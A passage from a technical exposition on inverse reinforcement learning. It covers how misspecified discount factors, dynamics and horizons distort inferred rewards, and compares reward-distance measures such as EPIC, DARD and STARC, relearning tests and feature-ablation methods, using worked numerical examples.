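The three-state chain from earlier shows the effect a wrong discount factor can have. Stopping at A earns 0.1, while continuing through B to C is worth 0.9 at the agent's true discount factor of 0.9.

Suppose the observer knows the reward for stopping but assumes a discount factor of 0.85. Rewards of 0 for entering B and 1.06 for entering C then explain the behaviour. So do rewards of 17 and −18.94, because 17 − 0.85 × 18.94 is also about 0.9. But with the true discount factor of 0.9, the second pair makes going on worth 17 − 0.9 × 18.94, or about −0.05, so an agent trained on those rewards with the true discount factor would prefer to stop.

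Shaping can still reverse the preference when the observer's guess at the discount factor is better. If the observer assumes 0.89, the potential at B must be above 81 instead of 17. Potentials have no upper limit, so an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can have this effect.

Skalse and Abate (2024) generalised this argument in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale where 0 means the rewards rank all policies identically, 1 means they rank them in opposite orders, and unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. If potential shaping does not change the behaviour a model predicts, as is true of all three models, then even a tiny error in the model's discount factor removes any guarantee that the inferred reward is less than 0.5 from the true one. The only exception is an environment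 where actions do not affect what happens next.

A test of behaviour can miss this kind of error completely. If the designer also uses 0.85 to train a soft-optimal policy on the rewards of 17 and −18.94, the policy goes on from A 69% of the time, just as the demonstrator does.

### Wrong transition probabilities

An error in the assumed dynamics works in a similar way, because reward can be moved between an action's possible outcomes without changing its expected reward under those dynamics. Rewards of 101 and −99 for two outcomes assumed to be equally likely average 1, but they average −1 if the probability of the better outcome is really 49%. A one-percentage-point error can therefore make an attractive action unattractive.

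Skalse and Abate prove that the three models again cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5, even if the assumed probabilities are wrong for only one action in one state. They illustrate the result with a grid where the floor may be slippery. If it is, an agent that tries to move right goes straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability.

One reward that fits their description gives 1 for any move to the right, −1 for any move to the left and 0 otherwise. Another gives −1 for a straight move to the right and 2 for a diagonal one, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. On the slippery floor, both give an average of 1 for trying to go right, so they produce the same behaviour. On a dry floor, where every move is straight, the first favours going right and the second favours going left. An observer who watches an agent go right on a dry floor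 but wrongly believes the floor is slippery cannot tell the two rewards apart, and may infer the second, which would make an agent on that floor go left.

Skalse and Abate also show that small errors in the observed policy can matter, even when the behavioural model is correct. If a demonstrator chooses one of two options 50.1% of the time, an estimate of 49.9% reverses the inferred preference. This error is less worrying, because the demonstrator has almost no preference between the options. Requiring the whole reward to have some minimum size doesn't rule this case out, because a large shaping term can meet that requirement while the real preference stays tiny.

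### Choosing a horizon that is too short

Designers sometimes assume a short horizon on purpose, to save computation. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it can also improve the result when demonstrations are scarce. They fit a reward with a discount factor γ, train a policy with the same γ, and measure how much worse the policy does than the expert under the true reward and the true discount factor γ₀. With probability at least 1 − δ, their bound on this loss is

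2R / (1 − γ)² × √(log(|S||Π| / δ) / 2N) + R(γ₀ − γ) / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ))

R is the largest possible reward, N the number of recorded state–action pairs, |S| the number of states, and |Π| the number of policies that could be optimal at γ.

The square-root term measures overfitting. It shrinks with more data but grows quickly with γ, since 2/(1 − γ)² is 200 at γ = 0.9 and 20,000 at γ = 0.99. The other term is the loss from planning over too short a horizon, and it disappears when γ = γ₀. An intermediate γ can therefore give the lowest sum of the two terms.

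The number of possible policies also grows with γ. Xu and colleagues count one policy at γ = 0, where the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward. As γ approaches 1, they count at least 2.6 million policies for an environment with 10 states and 5 actions. The count assumes that the action with the highest immediate reward in each state is fixed. If the reward can favour any action in any state, even a completely short-sighted agent can follow any policy, as in the earlier example of the reward λ log π. The argument from this count is therefore weaker when the reward is a flexible function of state and action.

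To choose γ in practice, the researchers used cross-validation:

1. Put 80% of the recorded state–action pairs in a training set and the rest in a validation set.
2. Draw 20 discount factors between 0 and the true value.
3. For each one, fit a reward to the training set and compute its optimal policy.
4. Count the validation states where this policy and the expert choose different actions, and keep the discount factor with the fewest.

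They tested this on four tasks with a true discount factor of 0.99. Two were grids, one with 100 cells and 4 rewarding goals and the other with 225 cells and 6 goals. In the other two, the reward depended on nearby objects, either linearly or nonlinearly. They sampled ten environments for each task and used two algorithms, maximum-entropy IRL and an older method based on linear programming.

The best discount factor was below 0.99 in all four tasks, for both algorithms and every amount of data. With few demonstrations, the number of wrong actions usually first fell as γ increased, then rose sharply. Choosing γ by cross-validation worked almost as well as using an oracle that could check the policy against the expert in every state, and clearly better than using the true discount factor.

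The best γ also started high, fell as the amount of data increased, and then rose again. Xu and colleagues explain the high start by the many states with no recorded action, where a long horizon helps extend the expert's choices to neighbouring states. Their bound doesn't predict the high start, because its overfitting part is largest when data are scarcest, which should favour a small γ.

These results measure the policy's actions, so they support using a shorter horizon for imitation, but they don't show that the inferred reward is closer to what the expert wants. Cross-validation picks the discount factor that best predicts held-out actions. That factor may be far from the expert's own, in which case the theorems of Skalse and Abate guarantee nothing about the reward.

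### When the error stays bounded

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion. They describe the reward by a list of parameters θ, which they fit by maximum likelihood. They measure the error in the behavioural model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log ratio of the demonstrator's real action probabilities to the model's and is zero when the two agree.

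They first show that, if actions are continuous, a tiny error in the model can produce a very large error in θ. In their construction, the demonstrator overvalues a band around each recorded action. The bands are so narrow that they hardly change the demonstrator's overall behaviour, but they contain all the data. Such a bias would have to match the dataset exactly, so the researchers consider it unlikely in practice.

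Their positive result needs two conditions. One true θ must fit best, and the log-probability of every action must curve downwards in θ by at least some amount c > 0, a property called strong log-concavity. Then, on average over datasets,

squared error in θ ≤ (2 / c) × KL divergence

With unlimited data, no model can predict the demonstrator better than the demonstrator's own probabilities, so moving from the true θ to the fitted one can improve the average log-likelihood by at most the KL divergence. Because of the curvature, a θ at distance d from the best fit has an average log-likelihood at least cd²/2 lower. The true θ can therefore be far from the fitted one only if the KL divergence is large.

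For example, suppose a demonstrator chooses between two options whose values differ by θ, and the true θ is 1. The assumed model predicts that the demonstrator chooses the better option 73% of the time, but it actually does so 80% of the time. The KL divergence is 0.013. The fitted θ is log 4, or 1.39, which gives a squared error of 0.15. If θ can lie between −2 and 2, c is about 0.105 and the bound is 0.24. If θ can lie between −10 and 10, the bound rises to about 570, because c is tiny when the agent already chooses almost perfectly and a larger θ can hardly improve its choices.

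Log-concavity can fail in ordinary problems. It requires that if an action becomes less attractive as θ rises, it doesn't become attractive again at higher θ. Hong and colleagues give a nine-cell grid where going up is optimal for θ between 0 and 4 and between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

They also bound the KL divergence in terms of the error in the discount factor, but the constant can be very large. With 5 actions, rewards of up to 3, a true discount factor of 0.98 and an assumed one of 0.97, the bound is 500. The result shows that the KL divergence must eventually shrink as the assumed discount factor approaches the true one, but it gives little idea of how large the divergence is when the two still differ.

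### Experiments with biased demonstrators

The measured errors were much smaller than these bounds allow. In three small grids, a simulated demonstrator could reach a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, and had a 30% chance of moving in the wrong direction at each step. Some demonstrators underestimated this chance, and others discounted the future too heavily. The observer inferred the goal's value, assuming the demonstrator had neither bias. Small differences in behaviour led to small errors in the inferred value.

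Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's horizontal position. Ten people supplied demonstrations, and often crashed before moving far enough sideways because they failed to allow for gravity. The researchers trained a network to imitate these people and treated it as the true human policy. The error in the inferred position fell as they moved the observer's model from near-optimal play towards this policy.

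Each of these experiments inferred a single number from a limited range and took the rest of the reward as known. This makes them a mild test, because an observer who can adjust only the value of the goal cannot wrongly infer a reward for anything else, such as 17 for passing through a doorway.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality impaired reward inference far more than the type of irrationality did when the observer modelled it correctly. They found this in both random environments and a driving task. In one grid, a short-sighted demonstrator could consider only the nearer of two rewards. An observer that assumed Boltzmann rationality took the demonstrator's route as evidence that the far reward was not much larger, though the demonstrator had never taken that reward into account.

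### Why the theorems and the experiments seem to conflict

Skalse and Abate's results and those of Hong and colleagues can both be right about the same algorithm. Skalse and Abate asked whether any pair of rewards could cause a large error, so one bad pair is enough for a negative result. Hong and colleagues measured errors for particular rewards and natural biases.

The condition on curvature explains much of the gap. In the chain with an assumed discount factor of 0.85, the observer can raise the potential at B without changing the predicted behaviour. The log-likelihood is flat in that direction, so c is zero and the bound of Hong and colleagues doesn't apply. Their experiments had no such direction, because the only unknown number affected behaviour. Skalse and Abate make the related criticism that real problems rarely have a unique best-fitting reward. They also object to measuring error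 by the distance between parameters, since doubling a reward changes its parameters a lot without changing which policies are better.

The reward inferred along a flat direction depends on the rest of the pipeline. In the chain, the penalty on squared rewards selected rewards of about 0.50 and 0.45 at the true discount factor. When the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.85, the same penalty selects about 0.52 and 0.44. At the true discount factor, these new rewards make going on worth 0.92 instead of 0.9, a trivial error.

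The worst case is therefore probably rare for algorithms that prefer small or simple rewards. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible rewards could remove some of their negative results, provided the true reward is still allowed. Nobody can check this condition from the demonstrations alone. A large reward network with a weak penalty can reach more of the bad cases than a reward with a single parameter can, and the evidence from Hong and colleagues has little bearing on such networks.

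### Varying the assumptions along with the network

A study that varies only the embedding or the network does not test for this source of error. Five networks fitted with the same wrong discount factor could all misjudge how much the demonstrator values distant rewards, yet agree so closely that the inferred reward looks stable.

The assumed discount factor can also affect the results of a sweep over the embedding dimension. A small embedding may be unable to represent the shaping that would make up for a wrong discount factor, so the model fits worse. A larger embedding may represent that shaping, which improves the fit and changes the learned reward. A researcher who kept the discount factor fixed during the sweep could easily conclude, wrongly, that the small embedding had left out something the demonstrator cares about.

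The remedy is to refit the reward at several plausible discount factors for each embedding or network, then compare both the policies and the rewards, with the rewards compared at one common discount factor. Refitting with slightly different transition probabilities, for instance from resampled data, tests the assumed dynamics in the same way. The demonstrator's assumed randomness needs less attention because in theory it only rescales the reward. It still matters if the designer penalises large weights, because the penalty has a stronger effect on a reward that needs a larger scale to explain the same choices.

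## Measuring how far two learned rewards differ

After refitting a reward with another embedding, network or discount factor, a researcher measures how far the new reward is from the old one. Subtracting one from the other is misleading. The original chain rewards of 0 and 1 differ from the shaped rewards of 4.5 and −4 by 4.5 and 5, yet both pairs lead to the same policy. A reward of 0.01 for reaching a goal differs from a penalty of 0.01 by only 0.02, but they lead to opposite behaviour.

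Some measures avoid this by standardising the two rewards before comparing them. Others compare the behaviour that the rewards predict or produce.

### EPIC

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which needs no policy training. It first puts each reward into a canonical form, which is the same for every shaped version of that reward:

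C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM

Here m(s) is the average reward for leaving state s, over random actions and random next states, and M is the average of m over all states. Raising a state's potential by 1 lowers the reward for every transition out of it by 1, which also lowers m(s) by 1, so subtracting m(s) cancels the change. The term γm(s′) cancels the change in reward for transitions into the state, and γM removes what is left.

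EPIC then computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a sample of transitions, and converts it to a distance with the same formula as before:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The correlation ignores scale, so D is 0 for two rewards that differ only by shaping and a positive multiple.

In the earlier two-room example, the agent earns 1 for each step it starts in the kitchen. The table compares that reward with a version shaped by a potential of 10 in the kitchen, and with a reward that adds a bonus of 1 for changing rooms. The discount factor is 0.9, and all four moves are equally likely in the sample.

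| Move | Original | Shaped | With bonus | Canonical form of original and shaped | Canonical form with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to hall | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.45 | −0.95 |
| Hall to kitchen | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Kitchen to hall | 1 | −9 | 2 | −0.45 | 0.05 |
| Kitchen to kitchen | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 | −0.05 |

For the shaped reward, m is 4.5 in the hall and −4.5 in the kitchen, and M is 0. The canonical reward for moving from the hall to the kitchen is therefore 9 − 0.9 × 4.5 − 4.5 = 0.45, the same as for the original reward. Without the canonical form, the correlation would give a distance from the original of 0.92 for the shaped reward and 0.38 for the reward with the bonus. EPIC gives distances of 0 for the shaped reward and 0.41 for the reward with the bonus.

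If a reward depends only on the current state, its canonical form depends only on the next state's reward, and EPIC reduces to a plain correlation. Shen and colleagues used this simplification in their text environments and averaged the result over single trajectories, so their figures are not comparable with EPIC distances computed over a broad sample of transitions.

The canonical form also depends on the discount factor γ. If a reward fitted with γ = 0.85 includes some shaping, computing EPIC with γ = 0.9 will not fully cancel it.

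EPIC can distinguish rewards that produce the same behaviour in one environment but different behaviour in another. Gleave and colleagues compared two such rewards for a small grid with a cliff and found an EPIC distance of 0.27. Both rewards have the same optimal policy if every move succeeds, but if the agent might slip, one favours a safer route along the top.

A small EPIC distance also limits regret, the return an agent loses by optimising the wrong reward. For optimal policies, Gleave and colleagues prove that

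regret ≤ 16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖ is the typical size of the reward, and K is large if the sample under-represents transitions that the two optimal policies make. The guarantee is weak in practice. With 10 states, 5 actions and uniform sampling, K can be as large as 500, so at γ = 0.9 the bound is 80,000‖R‖D. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and have a typical size of 1, regret cannot exceed 20, so the bound is informative only for distances below 0.00025.

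### DARD and impossible transitions

EPIC computes m(s) by pairing each state with random next states, including ones the agent could never reach in a single step. For example, a household robot's reward model would have to score a jump across the room, and the score could be almost anything because the model's training data contain nothing similar.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, addressed this with the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD). It uses a model of the environment to choose the next states:

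C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

A is a random action, S′ is a state it leads to from s, and S″ is a state it leads to from s′. The last term may still pair two states that cannot follow each other, but they are usually close together. The correlation and conversion to a distance are the same as in EPIC.

Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances in a task where an agent steers around bouncing balls. They trained a network to reproduce a shaped version of the true reward, and policies trained on the network's reward did as well as policies trained on the shaped reward. The EPIC distance between the network's reward and the true reward was 0.69, close to the 0.71 expected for an unrelated reward, while the DARD distance was 0.03.

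In a robot-arm task, EPIC ranked two learned rewards in the wrong order. Policies trained on the first achieved returns of 82 and those trained on the second 33, but EPIC placed the first 0.18 from the true reward and the second 0.17. DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.050 and 0.064, though the gap is small for such a large difference in return.

Wulfe and colleagues found that noise in the reward model can dominate a DARD comparison when neighbouring transitions all have similar rewards, as in a robot simulation with very short time steps. DARD also assumes that the environment will keep working the same way, so it is a poor choice for judging whether two rewards would still agree if the environment changed.

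### STARC and its bounds on regret

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, developed a family of distances called standardised reward comparison (STARC) metrics. These treat two rewards as identical exactly when they rank all policies in the same order in a given environment. That requires removing shaping and also any transfer of reward between an action's possible outcomes that leaves its average unchanged. One canonical form that does both is

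C(s, a) = average of [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] − V(s)

The average is over the next states that the action can lead to. V is the expected discounted return of some fixed policy, such as random actions, under the reward R. The next step divides the canonical reward by its size, for example the square root of the sum of its squared values, to remove differences in scale. The final step measures the distance between the two scaled rewards. Halving the straight-line distance puts it between 0 and 1.

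In the two-room example, an agent that presses buttons at random has V = 4.5 in the hall and 5.5 in the kitchen. The canonical values are again −0.45 and 0.45, and the final distance to the reward with the bonus is still 0.41. The two methods differ when outcomes are random. In the earlier example of two equally likely outcomes, STARC treats rewards of 1 and 1 as equivalent to rewards of 10 and −8, while EPIC treats them as different. STARC's result is correct for this environment, but EPIC's is more useful if the probabilities may change.

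Skalse and Abate used a STARC metric for their results on wrong discount factors. They describe unrelated rewards as about 0.5 apart, but the halved formula gives 0.71 for rewards whose standardised forms are perpendicular.

The main theorem concerns a move from policy π₁ to a policy π₂ that scores at least as well under reward R₂. If J₁ is the expected return under reward R₁, and d is the STARC distance between the two rewards, then

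J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d

Some pair of policies also loses at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d. U and L are positive constants for the environment and the chosen metric. A small distance therefore guarantees a small worst-case loss, and a large distance guarantees a large loss for some such pair. A distance of 0.1 does not imply a loss of 10% of the return, because U may be large.

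Skalse and colleagues criticise EPIC's bound for measuring regret relative to the size of the reward instead of the range of returns that policies can achieve. Suppose two rewards both give 100 for many transitions the agent can never make, but differ by small amounts on the transitions it can make. The shared values can bring the EPIC distance close to 0, even if an agent that optimises one reward gets the worst possible return under the other. EPIC also doesn't provide a lower bound on regret. Gleave and colleagues had already pointed out that no distance can provide one for every environment, because in some environments actions make no difference. STARC avoids this problem by depending on the environment.

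They also object that DARD has no proven bound on regret and that rewards for impossible transitions can still affect it.

To compare the distances, Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, and calculated regret for 49,152 pairs of rewards. The correlation between regret and distance was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD, and 0.86 for a comparable STARC metric. With different norms for measuring size, the correlation for EPIC's canonical form fell to 0.05.

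Estimates from samples can be much less accurate. On a simulated robot arm, the researchers compared a reward with a shaped copy of itself, using a version of STARC that runs from 0 to 2. The true distance was 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates were 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the reward's exact opposite. The three were ranked correctly, but someone who saw only the 0.90 estimate could easily conclude that the rewards were substantially different. A researcher can check for this error by estimating the distance from a reward to a shaped copy of itself before interpreting any other distance.

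### Choosing the transitions

All of these estimates depend on which transitions the researcher samples. Gleave and colleagues showed this with a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward for a maze except that it gives a higher reward at a false goal behind a wall. The EPIC distance between the two rewards was 0.00005 on transitions from an expert policy, 0.017 on transitions from random actions, and 0.40 on transitions from a mixture of the two policies, which reached the false goal more often. Policies trained on Mirage performed very badly, and only the distance measured on the mixture was large enough to be a useful warning of this.

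The sample affects both the canonical form and the correlation in EPIC. DARD stays close to the sampled transitions, so its values can change a lot between an expert's data and random data. STARC's canonical form depends on the environment's transition probabilities, and an estimate of the distance also depends on the sampled transitions. Calculating STARC exactly requires no sample but is practical only in small environments.

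Broad samples are hard to obtain. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) give the example of a grid with 100 cells, which has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions. An agent that moves only to neighbouring cells can make fewer than 400 of them. They argue that EPIC and DARD both become unreliable when most transitions are missing, and that the values STARC needs take a lot of computation. Their alternative adds further averages to the canonical form to allow for unsampled transitions. In tests on rewards from IRL, rewards inferred from the same agent were closer under this measure than rewards inferred from different agents.

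*A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses EPIC to check the rewards learned by CoMI-IRL, the method described earlier that groups demonstrations by aim. It reports that on four robot tasks, these rewards were closer to the true reward than those of a rival method. On a fifth, a reaching task, rewards learned from a single arm configuration were far from the true reward because they penalised the other configuration, whereas the true reward does not depend on configuration. Taking the higher of the group rewards at each point reduced the distance.

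The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats a lower EPIC distance to the true reward as a sign of a better reward model. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared rewards revised over several rounds with a reference reward and found little support for this. The rank correlation between EPIC distance and benchmark score was −0.08 on one set of robot tasks and 0.08 on another. These rewards did not come from IRL, and the 1,024 sampled transitions came from competent policies, which may rarely visit the states where rewards differ most. EPIC distance gives only an upper bound on regret, so a reward far from the reference can still train a good policy.

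### Held-out likelihood and similar trajectories

A researcher with real demonstrations usually has no true reward to compare a learned reward with, but can still measure the distance between two learned rewards or test each one on behaviour.

Held-out action likelihood is the probability the fitted model assigns to demonstrated actions it did not train on. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this kind of prediction error from error in the reward's parameters. Under either noisy model of the demonstrator, rewards that differ only by shaping or by moving reward between outcomes have the same likelihood.

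Average log-likelihood can also hide a real disagreement in a rare state. Suppose the demonstrator chooses one of two actions 73% of the time in a state that makes up one step in 1,000. A reward that reverses this preference gives the preferred action a probability of 27%. The average log-likelihood falls by only 0.0005 per step, which sampling noise can easily hide. The error could still be serious if the state is a junction just before a cliff. Reporting likelihood separately for important states makes such errors easier to find.

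Trajectory similarity measures how closely a trained policy's routes match the demonstrator's, as in the comparison of taxi routes. It can show that small errors in single actions add up to a different route, which likelihood may miss. But it provides little information about how the reward ranks options the policy doesn't choose. Gleave and colleagues describe a person who prefers A to B and B to C. If a learned reward ranks A first but C above B, the agent still goes to A and the trajectories match. If A becomes unavailable, the agent goes to C, the person's least favourite option.

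### The relearning test

The relearning test trains a new policy from scratch on the frozen learned reward. Szot and colleagues applied it to BC-IRL and competing methods. Benchmarks usually measure the new policy's return under the true reward.

Gleave and colleagues ran such a test in a maze. The table shows their results from nine training runs per reward, with EPIC distances computed on transitions from random actions. Returns closer to zero are better.

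| Reward | EPIC distance from true reward | Policy trained alongside | New policy, same maze | New policy, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | none | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | none | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | none | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, state only | 0.57 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, state and action | 0.78 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

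The original adversarial IRL policies almost matched the policy trained on the true reward, but the new policies failed even in the same maze. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the learned rewards were reasonable only on the transitions that the original policies made. The state-only result conflicts with that of Fu and colleagues, who trained successful policies on their learned state-only reward in a version of this maze. Adversarial training is sensitive to its settings, so differences in implementation may explain the conflict.

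A reward can fail the test without being wrong, because the learning algorithm may not find the rewarding states, as with the adversarial IRL reward that needed 15 million training steps instead of 5 million. Passing does not prove that a reward is right, since the constant reward that makes Hopper hop would pass, as would any shaped version of the true reward.

When there is no true reward to compare two learned rewards against, a researcher can train a policy on each and score it under the other. Each score needs a scale, such as the range from a random policy's score to the best known policy's score under the scoring reward. If both policies score well, the two rewards agree about good behaviour in that environment, although both may differ from the demonstrator's true reward.

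### More training for the old policy, worse rewards for new ones

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied what makes relearning fail, using preference learning rather than IRL from demonstrations. A program supplied the preferences, choosing between pieces of behaviour with Bradley–Terry probabilities based on the true reward, so the results do not reflect inconsistent human judgements.

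In the first experiment, the HalfCheetah robot had to run forwards. The algorithm repeatedly trained a policy on the current reward, collected pieces of its behaviour for comparison, and refitted the reward. The researchers varied the total number of training steps for this original policy, up to 8 million, but kept the number of comparisons at 2,000. For each number of steps, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each, making 50 relearning runs.

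Larger budgets improved the original policy but made the new policies worse. A researcher who tested only the original policy would have chosen the largest budget, which gave the worst reward for training a new policy.

The comparison data may explain this. With a budget of 8 million steps, most of the behaviour that the program compared already earned high rewards, while with 1 million steps the data covered low, medium and high rewards more evenly. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model overfitted to good behaviour and gave poor guidance to a new policy, which starts by behaving badly. They did not test this explanation by varying the data at a fixed budget.

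The effect did not appear in a small 100-cell grid. The EPIC distance from the true reward began to rise there after 400,000 training steps, but new policies did not get noticeably worse. The researchers suggest that in such a simple environment, the original policy either finds the best behaviour for the learned reward or explores so little that reward learning fails completely.

### Reward ensembles

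In the second experiment, a wall with a two-cell gap divided a 400-cell grid into an inside half and an outside half. The agent earned reward for staying inside. Because the original policy usually stayed there, the comparisons contained little information about the outside, and a single reward network could give some outside cells very high rewards by accident.

With a single network, some new policies did much better than the original policy, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. McKinney and colleagues then used an ensemble of five networks, training each on a different random resample of the comparisons and averaging their normalised outputs. Over 20 seeds, every new policy did at least as well as the original policy trained on the same reward. The ensemble barely changed the original policies' performance.

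Averaging helps because the networks tend to make different errors in places with little data. If five errors are independent and equally variable, the standard deviation of their average is about 45% of a single error's. Averaging therefore makes a false peak in one network less likely to exceed the true rewards inside. It won't remove an error that all five networks share, for instance because they lack the same input.

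In this grid, McKinney and colleagues calculated each new policy directly from the reward instead of training it by trial and error, so poor policy training cannot explain the failures, though it might in HalfCheetah. But they designed the environment to leave a large area unexplored, and they warn that ensembles and smaller training budgets may not solve the problem in more complex tasks.

### Later relearning studies

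*EvIL* (2024) found the same problem in IRL itself. On continuous control tasks, rewards from conventional IRL algorithms consistently failed to train optimal agents from scratch, even in the environment the demonstrations came from. *EvIL* made retraining more successful by changing the IRL procedure and searching for a shaping term that helps a new agent learn quickly. As with BC-IRL, shaping that speeds up learning is not evidence about what the demonstrator wants.

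Two other studies retrain policies on rewards from adversarial IRL. *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (2024) compares training a policy during IRL with training one from scratch on the final reward. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) changes the physical parameters of a simulation before retraining, which also tests whether the reward transfers.

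The result of a relearning test can depend on how long training lasts. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrected faulty rewards using human feedback, then trained new policies with different random seeds. The new policies were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, but in the glucose task, performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. A relearning test should therefore run past the original number of steps and report the whole learning curve.

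*IR³* (2026) applied the test to language models. It reconstructed a reward from a trained model's behaviour, then used that reward to train a new model from the same starting point. The new models recovered 96–99% of the improvement in true reward that the original training had produced. In one comparison, a language model acting as judge preferred the new model's answers to the original's 48.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if they were indistinguishable. *IR³* retrained models because two rewards can be highly correlated and still differ in the regions that most affect training.

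### Which measure answers which question

| Measure | Question it answers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Do the rewards agree, apart from shaping and scale, even if the environment may change? | Learned rewards may be meaningless on impossible transitions |
| DARD | Do they agree on transitions close to those the environment allows? | Differences that matter only after the environment changes |
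| STARC | Do they rank policies in the same order in this environment? | Differences that matter after a change; sampled estimates can be far too high |
| Held-out action likelihood | How well does the fitted model predict the demonstrator's next action? | Shaping, and errors in rarely visited states |
| Trajectory similarity | Does the trained policy follow the demonstrator's routes? | Preferences between options that the policy never needs |
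| Relearning test | Can the frozen reward train a new policy to behave well? | Wrong rewards that still produce good behaviour; failure may come from the training algorithm |

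## Removing input features: masking, permuting and retraining

A researcher can also use these measures to study a single reward by removing one input feature and seeing how much the reward, its predictions or the policy trained on it changes. The result depends heavily on how the researcher removes the feature.

Masking keeps the fitted reward network and replaces a feature's value with an uninformative one, such as zero in the earlier example of the taxi model's lane feature. Permuting is a form of masking that shuffles the feature's recorded values, so each state receives the value from another state. Both test whether the fitted model uses the feature. A retraining ablation deletes the feature and refits the model, which tests whether a model trained on the same data can do as well without it.

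The usual score for a permuted feature is

importance = average loss with shuffled values − average loss with original values

In IRL, the loss can be the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions. The reward network stays fixed, but the researcher has to compute a new soft-optimal policy from the altered reward to calculate this loss, which isn't necessary with preference models.

### A goal and a colour that always coincide

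Suppose an agent crosses white tiles to reach a goal tile, which is green in every demonstration. Feature g is 1 on the goal tile and 0 elsewhere, and feature c is 1 on a green tile and 0 elsewhere. The demonstrations imply that the goal tile is worth 1 more than any other tile, so the weights on g and c must sum to 1, but any split between them fits equally well. As with the duplicate height readings, a small penalty on squared weights splits the sum equally, giving the reward 0.5g + 0.5c. The penalty also shrinks both weights slightly, which the table leaves out.

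| Test | Reward on the goal tile | Reward on other tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 0 |
| Mask c with zero | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mask g with zero | 0.5 | 0 |
| Retrain without c | 1 | 0 |
| Retrain without g | 1 | 0 |
| Retrain without both | 0 | 0 |

Masking either feature halves the reward gap between the goal and the other tiles, so the fitted model uses both. Retraining without one of them leaves the gap unchanged because the remaining feature takes over the full weight. Retraining without both removes the gap completely, so the single-feature retraining results don't show that the features are unimportant.

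The effect of masking c also depends on the measure. On every tile in the demonstrations, the masked reward is half the original, so the optimal policy is the same and the EPIC distance on those transitions is 0. But the likelihood changes, because a soft-optimal agent choosing once between the goal and another tile picks the goal 73% of the time under the original reward and 62% under the masked one.

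To see how the model treats the two features separately, the researcher needs tiles that have one feature without the other. The model gives 0.5 to both a white goal tile and a green tile that is not the goal. The reward 0.9g + 0.1c would fit the demonstrations equally well but give these tiles 0.9 and 0.1. Scoring the tiles shows how much the model rewards each feature. To learn what the demonstrator wants, the researcher needs new demonstrations in which the demonstrator has to choose between them.

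CoinRun, a video game used in research, has the same ambiguity because the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes how agents can confuse running to the right with getting the coin. Removing either cue from those levels would not show which of the two the designer intended.

One response is to report model class reliance, which is how much a feature matters across all models that fit nearly as well as the best one. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) attributes the idea to Fisher and colleagues. In the tile example, the weight on c could be 0, 1 or −2 if the weight on g made up the difference. Reporting that range would show readers that the equal split came from the penalty.

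### What to put in place of a feature

A masked feature still needs a value, and the choice can change the result. Zero is a natural choice when it means "absent", as it does for the colour. But for the height of a robot's cup, zero means the cup is on the floor. Using the feature's mean keeps a linear reward's average unchanged, but the mean may not match any real state. For example, if one recorded tile in ten is green, the mean of c is 0.1, although c is either 0 or 1 for each tile.

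Even a constant shift in the reward can matter when the agent's behaviour determines how long an episode lasts. Suppose reaching the goal ends the episode, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent can wander forever.

- With c set to 0, wandering earns nothing and the goal pays 0.5, so the agent goes to the goal.
- With c set to its mean of 0.1, wandering earns 0.05 per step, for a total of 0.5. The goal pays 0.55, so the agent still prefers it, though only just.
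- With c set to 1, wandering earns 0.5 per step, for a total of 5. The goal pays 1, so the agent avoids it.

The gap between the goal and the other tiles is 0.5 in all three cases. A researcher who retrained a policy after setting c to 1 could wrongly conclude that the colour was the agent's only reason for going to the goal.

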